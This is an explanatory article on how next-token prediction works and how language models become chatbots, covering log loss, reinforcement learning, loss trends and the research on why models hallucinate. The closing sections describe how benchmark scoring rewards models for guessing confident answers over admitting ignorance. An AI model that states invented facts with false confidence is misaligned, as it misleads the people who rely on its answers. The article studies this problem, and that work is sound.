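# Risks from widely accessible next-token prediction systems

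## What is next-token prediction, and how does it become a chatbot?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Companies build the models behind today's chatbots mainly by next-token prediction. They run the program on real writing, have it estimate which token comes next, and adjust it to give the true next token a higher probability. A token is a word or a piece of a word. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (Wyatt, Joshi and Salim, 2025) describes next-token prediction as the dominant way both to train modern models and to produce text with them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from next-token prediction on a very large body of data.

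The risks come partly from the method, which favours likely text whether or not it is true, and partly from access, since anyone who can type a sentence can use such a system to write a school essay or help commit fraud.

### Tokens and the chain rule

Before training starts, the developers fix a vocabulary of tokens. *Language Models*, a tutorial for general readers (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023), describes the usual method. The vocabulary starts with every individual character, so that the model can handle any string. A program then finds the pair of neighbouring entries that occurs most often in a sample of text, adds the joined pair as a new entry, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words end up as one token, while rare ones stay in pieces. Words from a language that barely appears in the sample get split into long runs of short tokens, which affects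 the model's performance in that language. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, including some that exist only to mark up conversations.

Given some text, the model outputs one number for each token in the vocabulary: the probability that this token comes next. The numbers add up to one. A single prediction consists of nothing more than that list, and getting from it to the probability of a whole text takes the chain rule of probability:

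P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token, and a model gives "really" a probability of 0.02 after "I", "like" 0.1 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.2 after "I really like". The probability that a text beginning with "I" continues with "really like chocolate" is then 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.0004.

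*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) explains that, by the chain rule of probability, for any distribution over texts, including the one that careful human writers produce, some next-token predictor reproduces it exactly. So working one token at a time does not in itself limit what a model could write, but training may not find that predictor.

### Log loss and one training step

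Training requires a single number that measures how badly the model predicted. The standard choice is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 0.5 and 4.6 for 0.01, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The loss for a longer text is the average over its tokens. The three predictions above have losses of 3.91, 2.30 and 1.61, which average 2.61. Their sum, 7.82, is the negative logarithm of 0.0004, because logarithms turn the chain rule's product into a sum.

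Researchers often report perplexity, which is the number *e* raised to the average log loss. Here it is 13.6, so the model's uncertainty was, on average, about the same as in a choice among 13 or 14 equally likely tokens. Log loss is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that the total log loss is then the smallest number of bits that can store the text for a reader who has the same model, about 11.3 bits for the three words in the example. A better predictor is therefore a better compressor, and Pachocki treats the two words as interchangeable.

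Nearly all language models are neural networks, programs with an enormous number of adjustable values called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters so that the loss falls. Serrano and colleagues compare the process to a hiker trying to find the deepest valley at night, who feels which way the ground drops most steeply, takes a small step that way, and repeats. In training, the direction of each step is calculated using calculus.

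One step can be worked by hand. Suppose that after "I really like" only three continuations are possible, and that the true text has "chocolate". Internally the model computes a score for each token, and it turns scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing by the total. For this arrangement the steepest way down has a simple form. The true token's score goes up in proportion to one minus its probability, and every other token's score goes down in proportion to its own probability. With a step size of 1:

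| Next token | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| chocolate (true) | 0.20 | +0.80 | 0.46 |
| tea | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.31 |
| music | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.23 |

The log loss drops from 1.61 to 0.78. In a real model the step is much smaller, and the training program cannot change three scores in isolation. It adjusts parameters that the model also uses for every other prediction, so training on one sentence can alter its predictions in millions of others.

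"Tea" lost probability in that step even though it is also a plausible next word. Other sentences in the training data raise it again. Suppose "tea" follows those words 50% of the time in real text, "music" 30% and "chocolate" 20%. A model then gets the lowest possible average loss, 1.03, by outputting exactly those proportions. A model that gave "tea" a probability of 0.9 and split the rest evenly would average 1.55. Training to reduce log loss therefore moves the model's probabilities toward the frequencies in its data, and the average loss stays above zero wherever more than one next word is possible.

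Nobody has to label the data, because the text supplies both the inputs and the targets. A run of 1,001 tokens yields 1,000 training examples, each with one token as the target and all the tokens before it as the input. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on trillions of tokens. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which is a model that has been pretrained on text but not trained any further.

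Log loss on text kept out of training remains the basic measure of a base model, and in November 2026 OpenAI published a record of its own models' losses. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to 13 OpenAI models, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. This means the typical probability the models gave to the correct token grew by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second.

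Such figures are useful for comparing models within one series, but poor for comparing models from different companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that scores shift with the training data and with the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If one tokenizer splits a page into 100 tokens and another splits it into 80, two models that predict the page equally well overall will have different averages per token. Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact of measurement. He doubts it, but notes that OpenAI concedes the held-out sample is small.

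### Training on true text, writing from its own

The phrase "next-token prediction" covers two activities, and arguments about language models often go wrong by running them together.

In training, the model always predicts from the true preceding text. Even if it put most of its probability on "tea", the training program supplies the actual word, "chocolate", before the next prediction. This is called teacher forcing. Its large practical advantage is that the hardware can compute the predictions for all positions at once, because the whole text is known beforehand. The theoretical study *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) still describes teacher forcing as the way developers train such models in practice.

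When the model is in use, there is no true text to supply the next token, so the program picks one from the model's list of probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until the model produces a token that means "stop". This process is called autoregressive generation. From the second token on, the model predicts from text that includes its own output, and that output counts as given. The model can write a correction later, but the basic procedure doesn't erase earlier tokens.

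The program can always take the most probable token, which makes the output repeatable, or it can sample, which means drawing at random according to the probabilities. Sampling is why the same question can get different answers. Most systems allow something in between through a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to one, so "chocolate" in the table would rise from 0.46 to 0.58 and the two others would fall.

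Bachmann and Nagarajan distinguish training from generation because the two can fail separately. The common criticism that small mistakes accumulate over a long answer is about generation, and it assumes that the model learned to predict well during training. They are concerned that training itself may fail, because a model that is given part of the correct answer at every step may learn a shortcut that is useless when the correct answer is no longer provided.

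### From Shannon to GPT

In 1951 Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Labs, asked people to guess a passage of English letter by letter so that he could measure how predictable the language was. In one run the guesser got 89 of 129 characters of a detective story right. The essay *The Objective Wars* gives his result as between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character for a reader who has seen the previous hundred characters, against 4.75 bits for someone who knows only that there are 26 letters and a space. For decades afterwards, language models were mostly tables of how often short word sequences occur. Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003), in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, instead trained a neural network to predict the next word. It learned a list of numbers for each word, so that a sentence seen in training could inform predictions about many similar ones. Its perplexity was 10 to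 20% lower than that of the tables, but training took three weeks on 40 processors, too much computation for the gain at the time. In 2018 OpenAI's first GPT model, also trained on next-token prediction, set records on 9 of 12 language tasks. Within months Google's BERT, which filled in blanks using the words on both sides, overtook it, and next-token prediction looked as though it might lose out. OpenAI kept the objective and enlarged the model. GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) could take on new tasks from a written prompt alone, and the field then followed OpenAI's approach. ChatGPT, built on the same line of models, came out in late November 2022.

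Developers have since made small changes to this method. Several leading open-weight model families, including DeepSeek's, are now trained to predict a few tokens ahead as well as the next one. *The Objective Wars* calls the benefit to training contested. The benefit to speed is clearer, because the model can draft several tokens and then check them in one pass. The Meta researchers who proposed the method reported output about three times as fast. Diffusion, a competing method, differs more from next-token prediction. The model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, in any order.

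### From base model to assistant

A base model continues text, so it may not answer a question it is given. Given the line "What is the capital of Australia?", it may well produce more quiz questions, because a line like that often opens a quiz. Turning it into an assistant takes post-training, which usually combines several methods.

The gentlest way to turn a next-token predictor into a chatbot is to train it on example conversations. People or other models write requests and good replies, and special tokens mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Training continues with the same log loss as before. The model is still predicting text under teacher forcing, but on a narrower kind of text, in which an answer follows a question.

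In reinforcement learning from human preferences, the model writes two replies to the same request and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model to score any reply, on a scale where a reply one point ahead of another should win about 73% of comparisons. Then they adjust the first model to write replies that score higher. This step uses no reference text, so a reply can earn a high score even if nobody has written anything like it.

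In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a program scores the model's attempts at a task, such as a mathematics problem with a known result or a piece of code that must pass a set of tests. In a common version, the model makes several attempts at each problem. If three out of eight reach the right result, the update makes every token in those three more probable, including the tokens in any wrong steps, and every token in the other five less probable.

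Both kinds of reinforcement learning score whole responses that the model generated itself, so a current assistant is no longer trained only to predict text. It still produces its output one token at a time from a list of probabilities, but training has shifted those probabilities toward text that earned high scores, so they are no longer estimates of what a human author would write next. People disagree about how well "next-token predictor" still describes such a system.

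Accounts differ on what this later training contributes. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief science officer, credits reinforcement learning with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful, honest and harmless, and notes that pretraining loss reflects none of this. Raschka says that models acquire their knowledge in pretraining and that post-training helps them use it. OpenAI's record is consistent with either account. Mowshowitz observes that the company's base models barely differ in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He concludes that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and from reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer. That may credit post-training with too much. The research group Epoch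 AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning, longer working and more computing power per answer all arrived within the same few months, so their effects are hard to separate.

The closest to a direct estimate comes from Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, which covers open-weight models, those whose weights are public. It compared reasoning models whose base models predict text equally well, and found that their scores on a combined index of benchmarks still rose about 52% as fast as the best open-weight models were improving overall, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75%. This suggests that roughly half the recent progress of open-weight models came from something other than better text prediction. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading closed models.

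### Hosted services and open weights

A finished model is a large file of parameters, or weights. In a hosted service, the company keeps this file. Users send text to the company's computers through a website, an app or a programming interface, and get text back. The company can therefore filter what goes in and out, keep records, close accounts, and change or withdraw the model at short notice.

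Anyone can download an open-weight model such as gpt-oss, run it on their own hardware with nobody watching, and train it further, including training it not to refuse requests. The developer cannot recall the copies. Many people use open-weight models through a hosted service, which is much like using a closed model, but anyone can still bypass the service by downloading the file.

A developer can release a model's weights and keep the training data private. Open weights still let outsiders inspect how the model is built. For example, they can see from DeepSeek's published files that its models use multi-token prediction. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish how they pretrain their leading models. Pachocki wrote that even releasing OpenAI's loss figures took some consideration, because they give competitors a clearer view of where the company stands.

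## Why does predicting text produce general abilities?

Models that predict text better can usually do more, so competitors can learn something from OpenAI's loss figures. The standard explanation is that predicting text well requires more than grammar. Suppose a document contains "4,817 + 2,596 =". A program that cannot add but assigns equal probability to all 9,000 four-digit numbers has a log loss of 9.1, if the whole answer counts as one token. A program that can add has a loss near zero. Memorizing sums is a poor substitute for adding, because there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers and any training text will omit many of them.

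A detective story poses a longer problem of the same kind. Near the end, the inspector names the murderer. A predictor that assigns equal probability to ten characters has a loss of 2.3 on that name. One that has combined the clues might give the right name a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.1, but to do so it has to keep track of who was where, who had a motive and who lied. Predicting the next line of a mathematical proof is similar, because the line has to follow from the earlier ones, and most lines that merely sound like mathematics do not.

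According to Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for training models, the OpenAI team behind GPT-4.5 holds that a model can predict unseen text well only if it has found structure in it.

### Where shallow statistics would do as well

Knowledge would lower the loss, but so would simpler tricks, which a model may learn first. Rounding both numbers in the sum to the nearest hundred shows that the answer is between 7,300 and 7,500, and adding only the last digits shows that it ends in 3. Together these shortcuts leave 20 candidates and a loss of 3.0, so a program could remove two thirds of the original loss without carrying a digit. A predictor could also name the murderer more often than one time in ten by learning that the culprit is rarely the first person the police arrest.

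File compression gives a rough idea of how well such tricks work on ordinary text. The common program gzip replaces repeated strings with short references and gives frequent symbols short codes, without using the text's meaning. According to *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), gzip shrinks most text to about 0.33 of its size, while compression with a language model gets closer to 0.1 on familiar kinds of text such as Wikipedia. If the original text takes eight bits per character, gzip needs about 2.6 and the language model about 0.8, which is within the range Shannon estimated for human readers.

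Gzip shrinks the file by two thirds, and the language model's version is about 70% smaller than gzip's. The extra compression reflects a good deal of vocabulary and grammar, and may also reflect recall, since training data usually includes Wikipedia. The comparison shows that models have learned far more than repeated strings, but it cannot distinguish reasoning from a very large store of facts and phrases. Distinguishing them in a particular model requires testing it on new problems or examining the network's internal workings, where researchers have found some evidence of planning ahead.

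Average loss can hide improvements on hard predictions. In a novel of 100,000 tokens, identifying the murderer mightooth reduce the loss on one token by 2.2, which lowers the average by only about 0.00002. Most other tokens finish a common phrase or close a quotation. This averaging is one reason to expect what Weights & Biases reports, that small improvements in pretraining loss can bring disproportionately large changes in a model's behavior. Once a model has learned the easy patterns, it can reduce its loss further only by learning something harder, though that may be more facts rather than better reasoning.

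### A theorem about telling model text from real text

Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, formalized and proved part of this argument. They asked whether a model trained only to predict the next token also gets longer stretches of text right. An older kind of model, a table of three-word sequences, does not. Its output looks normal when examined three words at a time, but is easy to tell apart from real text when examined four or more words at a time.

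They define a test, or "distinguisher", as a program that reads an opening from a real text and a *k*-token continuation, then outputs 1 or 0. The test's advantage is the difference, over many runs, between how often it outputs 1 on real continuations and how often it does so on the model's continuations of the same openings. For example, if a test outputs 1 whenever a sum is wrong, and this happens in 1% of real continuations and 11% of the model's, its advantage is 0.1.

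Anyone who had such a test could use it to improve the model. For an advantage of 0.1, multiply the probability of every continuation that contains a wrong sum by *e* to the power −0.1, or about 0.90, and rescale the probabilities to add up to one. Wrong sums drop from 11% to about 10.1%. Cao and Vempala prove that a correction of this kind lowers the average log loss by at least

a² / 4k

where *a* is the advantage. With an advantage of 0.1 and a window of ten tokens, the guaranteed fall is 0.00025. Because windows overlap, the proof corrects only every *k*-th one, choosing whichever starting point helps most.

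It follows that if no correction can lower the loss by that much, no test with that advantage exists. A developer who reaches the lowest possible loss has therefore removed every such difference, without writing any of the tests or knowing what they would detect.

The corrected model has to contain the test as well as the original model, so it needs a bigger network. Cao and Vempala therefore train two networks, the second slightly larger than the first. If the larger one's loss is only slightly lower, the smaller one already passes every test up to the chosen size. If the improvement is bigger, they move up a size and compare again. Loss cannot keep falling by a fixed amount forever, so the search eventually ends. When the starting size is picked at random from a wide enough range, the first two networks are enough with probability at least 0.9.

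A small program can check a sum, so if the training text contains correct arithmetic, a model that often gets it wrong could still reduce its loss. The same is true of the steps of a proof, as long as a small program can check them.

The theorem has demanding assumptions. It covers recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token at a time and carries forward a working memory. Current language models are mostly transformers, which can look back at all the earlier text. The theorem also assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible for a network of the given size, but real training reduces the loss in small steps and isn't guaranteed to reach that minimum. Every test starts from an opening taken from real text, so the definition covers the first *k* tokens a model adds, not a long answer built on its own earlier output.

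The theorem does not guarantee that the model will run in a practical amount of time. The network size grows moderately with the window and does not depend on the length of the document, but the bound on running time grows faster than exponentially with the window. An example from Cao and Vempala shows why long running times are hard to avoid. A person can easily write "The prime factors of 49990139543 are ..." and complete it correctly by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. The model gets the product first and has to factor it, which researchers often assume to be intractable when the product comes from two large random primes. The theorem still applies because checking the answer takes only one multiplication, but the model it guarantees might take impractically long to find the factors.

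A model that met every condition of the theorem would still only resemble its training text. If 10% of real documents get some fact wrong, the model with the lowest loss also gets it wrong 10% of the time. A model that always stated the fact correctly would have a higher loss, and counting the errors would distinguish its text from real documents. The theorem therefore guarantees correct sums only where the training text has correct sums.

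### Learning from examples in the prompt

Log loss also favours models that can identify what kind of text they are given. Glossaries, quizzes and tables set up a pattern in their first lines and then keep to it, so a model that picks up the pattern early predicts the later lines better. Users can exploit this with a prompt that lists "hot → cold" and "up → down" and ends with "early →", which makes "late" a likely next token even if nobody trained the model to give opposites.

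Researchers call this in-context learning. The model's parameters do not change. The examples affect the output only because they are part of the text the model predicts from, so their effect ends when that text is removed.

A few examples can be enough for an ideal predictor to identify the pattern in a prompt. Suppose a prompt is initially equally likely to be a list of opposites or a list of loosely associated words, and the second word of each pair has a probability of 0.8 if the list contains opposites and 0.2 if it contains associations. Each example then multiplies the odds in favour of opposites by four, so the probability that the list contains opposites rises from 0.5 to 0.80 after one example, 0.94 after two and 0.98 after three. A trained network only approximates this calculation, but it must do so more closely to achieve a lower loss on such documents.

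In-context learning is the main reason one model can do so many jobs. A company that wanted to sort complaints by topic used to collect labelled examples and train a model just for that, then repeat the process for translation. Now it can put a few examples in a prompt or describe the job. A description works for much the same reason as examples do, because in real text a request for a summary often comes before a summary. Post-training makes the response far more dependable.

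People can use the model in ways nobody foresaw, both helpful and harmful. A good predictor of text will also tend to continue a bad pattern, such as giving another wrong answer when the examples in the prompt pair questions with wrong answers.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Some methods appear in the training text but too rarely for a model to use them by default. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues studied this with a deliberately simple task in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025). They gave small transformers rows of 50 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the correct answer was the product of the row.

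The training data had two forms. In the short form, the answer came straight after the row. In the long form, the text gave the running product after each number and ended with the answer, like a worked solution. The researchers varied the share of long examples because they assumed that the internet contains some correct, detailed solutions to hard problems, but not many.

Learning from the short form is very hard because changing any one of the 50 numbers flips the answer, so a model that uses 49 of them still does no better than guessing. Researchers believe the number of examples needed to learn to give the product in a single step grows exponentially with the length of the row. In the long form, each step multiplies only two numbers.

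When a quarter of the examples were in the long form, a model trained only on next-token prediction still performed at chance after about ten million examples if it always output the most probable token. When the researchers instead sampled at random from the model's probabilities in the same kind of setup, it wrote a long solution about a quarter of the time and got those right. Otherwise it gave a short answer and guessed, so its overall accuracy was about 62.5%.

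The model had learned the method, but the short answers that were more common in its training data masked this. The first token of a long solution is 1 or −1, and a short guess has an even chance of starting with the same token. If a quarter of the examples are long, the text after that token is a finished short answer with a weight of 0.75 × 0.5, or 0.375, and the start of a long solution with a weight of 0.25. The model is therefore more likely to stop than to continue, by 60% to 40%. The two become equally likely when a third of the examples are long, which is about where Tsilivis and colleagues found the threshold in their experiments.

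They then switched to reinforcement learning. In its simplest version, a program checks only the final answer. Accuracy rose from chance to 100% after training on a small number of further sequences, and the typical answer grew from one token to 50. Long solutions are always right and short guesses are right half the time, so long solutions make up a larger share of the correct answers than of all answers. If training keeps only the correct answers, one idealised round raises the share of long solutions from 25% to 40% (0.25 / 0.625), which is already past the threshold.

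The model failed because it had too few examples, not because the network was too small, since even a shallow transformer can represent the product of the whole row. With rows of 11 or 12 numbers, pretraining alone eventually succeeded. Reinforcement learning could fail if it started too early, even though the answers grew longer, presumably because the model had not yet learned to do the steps correctly. Tsilivis and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained models on multiplication, and when they gave Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, a mixture of short and long solutions to standard mathematics problems.

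This experiment clearly illustrates Raschka's view that post-training gives a model access to what it learned in pretraining. It depends on correct solutions being in the data, so it can't show what happens when nobody has written a solution down. OpenAI's models have since solved mathematical problems that had been open for years. No training text contained the full solutions, though many of the individual steps may have appeared there.

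The gains from reinforcement learning are also uneven. Epoch AI found that after reasoning models arrived, progress sped up on several measures of ability, but not on an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding test that gives a model five attempts and no outside tools. It suggests this may be because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on tasks with such tight limits.

### The fall in loss since early 2026

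Pachocki argues that loss is worth watching because it has stayed informative while tests of particular skills have not (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development*). *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of his post, describes the abilities he connects with each level of loss. The middle column converts each loss into the typical probability the model gave to the correct token.

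| Log loss on OpenAI's code | Typical probability | Ability that Pachocki connects with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to long-open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | About 50% | Further abilities, not yet known |

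Pachocki matched these levels to abilities after the fact, and Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which ability would appear at which level.

Cotra and Denain estimate that OpenAI's loss began falling faster in February 2026. They left the company's newest internal model out of the fit, so the faster decline does not depend on it. The cause is less clear. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, that ordinary catching up could explain it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, the company had struggled to enlarge its pretraining runs during those two years, then solved the problem and had both accumulated ideas and spare computing power to use.

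The published figures partly support this. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out within about a year of each other. It then stayed flat for a long time, which lowers the average rate of decline for the slow period. From 2022 to 2026, the loss fell from 0.99 to 0.76, or roughly 0.06 a year, which is well above the slow rate and well below the recent one. If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly than it did in 2026 once OpenAI has caught up. Pachocki thinks a rapid series of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, with AI contributing some of the ideas.

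The way loss was measured could explain some of the flat stretch. Mowshowitz notes a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and tends to fit more text into each token, which raises the loss per token, so an uncorrected switch would hide real progress. Raschka would like the same losses plotted against the computation used in training. Without that, outsiders cannot tell how much of the fall came from better methods and how much from larger runs.

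The philosopher Toby Ord also objects that OpenAI measured loss on code, which developers now emphasize more in training. Ivanov found that the choice of text mattered little for open-weight models. He measured the loss of 19 of them on code, web pages and a mixture of other text, and the three sets of results were closely correlated. Loss and release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in the models' scores on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. Kaplan also considers loss a good way to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

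Loss is a much poorer guide to the finished assistant's abilities. GPT-4o and o3, one of OpenAI's early reasoning models, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). OpenAI also cautions that writing out a chain of reasoning does not lower the measured loss, however much it helps with the answer (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026).

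A lower loss doesn't even guarantee more correct answers on the same questions. For example, two models might answer the same ten yes-or-no questions. The first gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 every time, so its preferred answer is right on all ten, and its average loss is 0.51. The second gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on eight questions and 0.4 on the other two, so it gets two wrong, but its average loss is only 0.19. Ivanov gives the more extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have an infinite loss but could still be arbitrarily capable.

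Some of any text is unpredictable even to a perfect reader, so the loss has a lower limit, but nobody knows what it is. 杨 reports that Pachocki acknowledges this and thinks small improvements may bring large gains in ability near the limit. On OpenAI's code, reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44% of the avoidable loss if the limit were 0.60, but 15% if it were 0.30.

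## Why do these systems state falsehoods so fluently?

Some facts are unpredictable because they never appeared in the training text. In May 2025, four researchers, three of them at OpenAI, asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of a member of their group, Adam Tauman Kalai. They told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different date in each of three attempts, and all three were wrong.

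A plausible but false statement like this is called a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that hallucinations have two causes. Fitting a model to text makes some errors unavoidable, even if every sentence in the training data is true. Afterwards, the tests that developers use to compare models reward guessing over admitting ignorance. The same four authors revised the argument and added experiments in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026).

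A model learns spelling and grammar thoroughly because their patterns recur in almost every sentence, but birthdays follow no pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, compares learning them to labelling photographs of pets with each pet's birthday, which would produce errors however advanced the program. A base model can therefore write a well-formed date with nothing to base it on, and readers can't tell from its form whether it is correct.

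### The Is-It-Valid problem

Kalai and colleagues connect writing to the yes-or-no problem of labeling a text as valid or not, which they call Is-It-Valid. They divide all the plausible texts of some kind into valid texts, V, and errors, E. Half the items to be labeled come from real text, which they assume is free of errors, and the other half are drawn at random from E.

Any language model can do the labelling, because it assigns a probability to every text. The rule is to label a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem then states:

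err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- **err** is the probability that a text the model writes is an error.
- **err_iiv** is the share of test items that the model labels wrongly.
- **|V|/|E|** is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- **δ** (delta) measures miscalibration. Take all the texts that the model labels valid. δ is the difference between how often the model writes one of them and how often one occurs in real text.

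Suppose the training text never gives a certain person's birthday. One of the 365 possible dates is valid and the other 364 are errors. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so it labels every date an error. It is right about all the errors in the test and wrong about all the valid items, which makes err_iiv 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem implies the model must be wrong at least 1 − 1/364 of the time, or 99.7%. Its actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

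Valid items make up half the test, so doubling the share of the test made up of valid items that the model wrongly rejects gives the share of real text that it rates below the threshold. If δ is zero, the model writes low-rated texts as often as they occur in real text. Valid low-rated texts make up at most |V|/|E| of its output, because there are at most |V| of them and each has probability at most 1/|E|. The other low-rated texts it writes are errors. The model may also label some errors valid. Each of those makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

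### What calibration has to do with it

A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors, and the theorem allows for this through δ. If real text always gives a date, "I don't know" never appears in it, but this model writes nothing else. So its δ is 1, and the bound falls below zero.

Training on log loss pushes a model away from that behavior. If the texts above the threshold occur more often in real text than in the model's output, raising their probabilities slightly would lower the loss, as the corrections in Cao and Vempala's proof do. A model trained to a minimum must therefore have a δ near zero, as long as the network can represent such a simple adjustment. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this. The base model's confidence closely matched how often it was right, and the match was worse after reinforcement learning.

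Several writers have concluded that hallucinations are inevitable. Kalai and colleagues reply that this is true only of base models. They describe a program that answers questions using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it models text poorly and has a large δ, which means it is badly calibrated. An assistant that declines to guess is also badly calibrated in this sense, because it departs from the frequencies in its training text. It could still be very good at judging how likely its own answers are to be right, which is what people usually mean by calibration.

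The theorem covers any model that assigns probabilities to texts, whether or not it predicts one token at a time. A diffusion model, which fills in blanks in any order, is therefore subject to the same bound. Kalai and colleagues consider the "autocomplete" view of language models no more statistically significant than the fact that people also produce one word at a time, though they add that a particular network design can introduce further errors. The *Nature* version gives next-word prediction more prominence, but its theorem is just as general. Replacing next-token prediction with another way of fitting a model to text would therefore not remove this cause of hallucination.

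### Facts that appear only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), Kalai and Vempala had already found a way to estimate how often a model will face a question like the unknown birthday. It is based on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much remains unseen. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the log, Turing's estimate of the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is 20 out of 100, or 20%.

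The same reasoning works for birthdays. Suppose the training data has 100 million statements of someone's birthday, and 20 million of these are the only mention of that person's date. Then about 20% of further birthday questions from the same source will be about people whose date the model has never seen. It can get those right only by luck, so a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The dates mentioned once serve only to estimate how many others are missing, so the estimate holds even if the model remembers every date it saw.

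The full bound, with *sr* for the share of one-off facts and *N* for the number of training examples, is:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The bound holds with a probability of at least 99%. With 364 wrong dates for each person and a δ of zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18% for 100 million training examples, but only about 8% for one million. It approaches the round figure of 20% when the training set is very large.

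Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem. A calibrated model learns how often writers give a date rather than decline to answer, and it gives dates at the same rate even for people it has never read about.

The theory fits the observation that models rarely get a country's capital or Einstein's birthday wrong, since the training text repeats these facts many times. Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the relationship between one-off facts, calibration and hallucination.

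References to books and articles fit this explanation less well. Authors list their publications on web pages and CVs, and other people cite them, so few should appear only once. Yet invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues answer that their bound is only a minimum, and that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. That is a fair defence of the theorem, but it means that counting the facts that appear only once can badly underestimate the errors on a given subject.

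Other errors have causes besides missing facts. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model receives the word as a few tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out first and correctly counted one. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training text, though post-training removes some of these, including common misconceptions.

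### Why post-training keeps the habit

Post-training could in principle teach a model to decline whenever it would otherwise guess, but it often doesn't. Kalai and colleagues blame the scoring of popular tests. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" earns the same as a wrong answer. Even a blind guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, so under these rules declining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is.

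Developers use such scores to choose training data and methods, and to decide which version of a model to release. A technique that replaces wrong answers with "I don't know" usually replaces a few right ones too, which lowers the score.

Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last row of the table shows the models' scores after subtracting one point for each wrong answer.

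| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| Declined | 2.6% | 63.2% |
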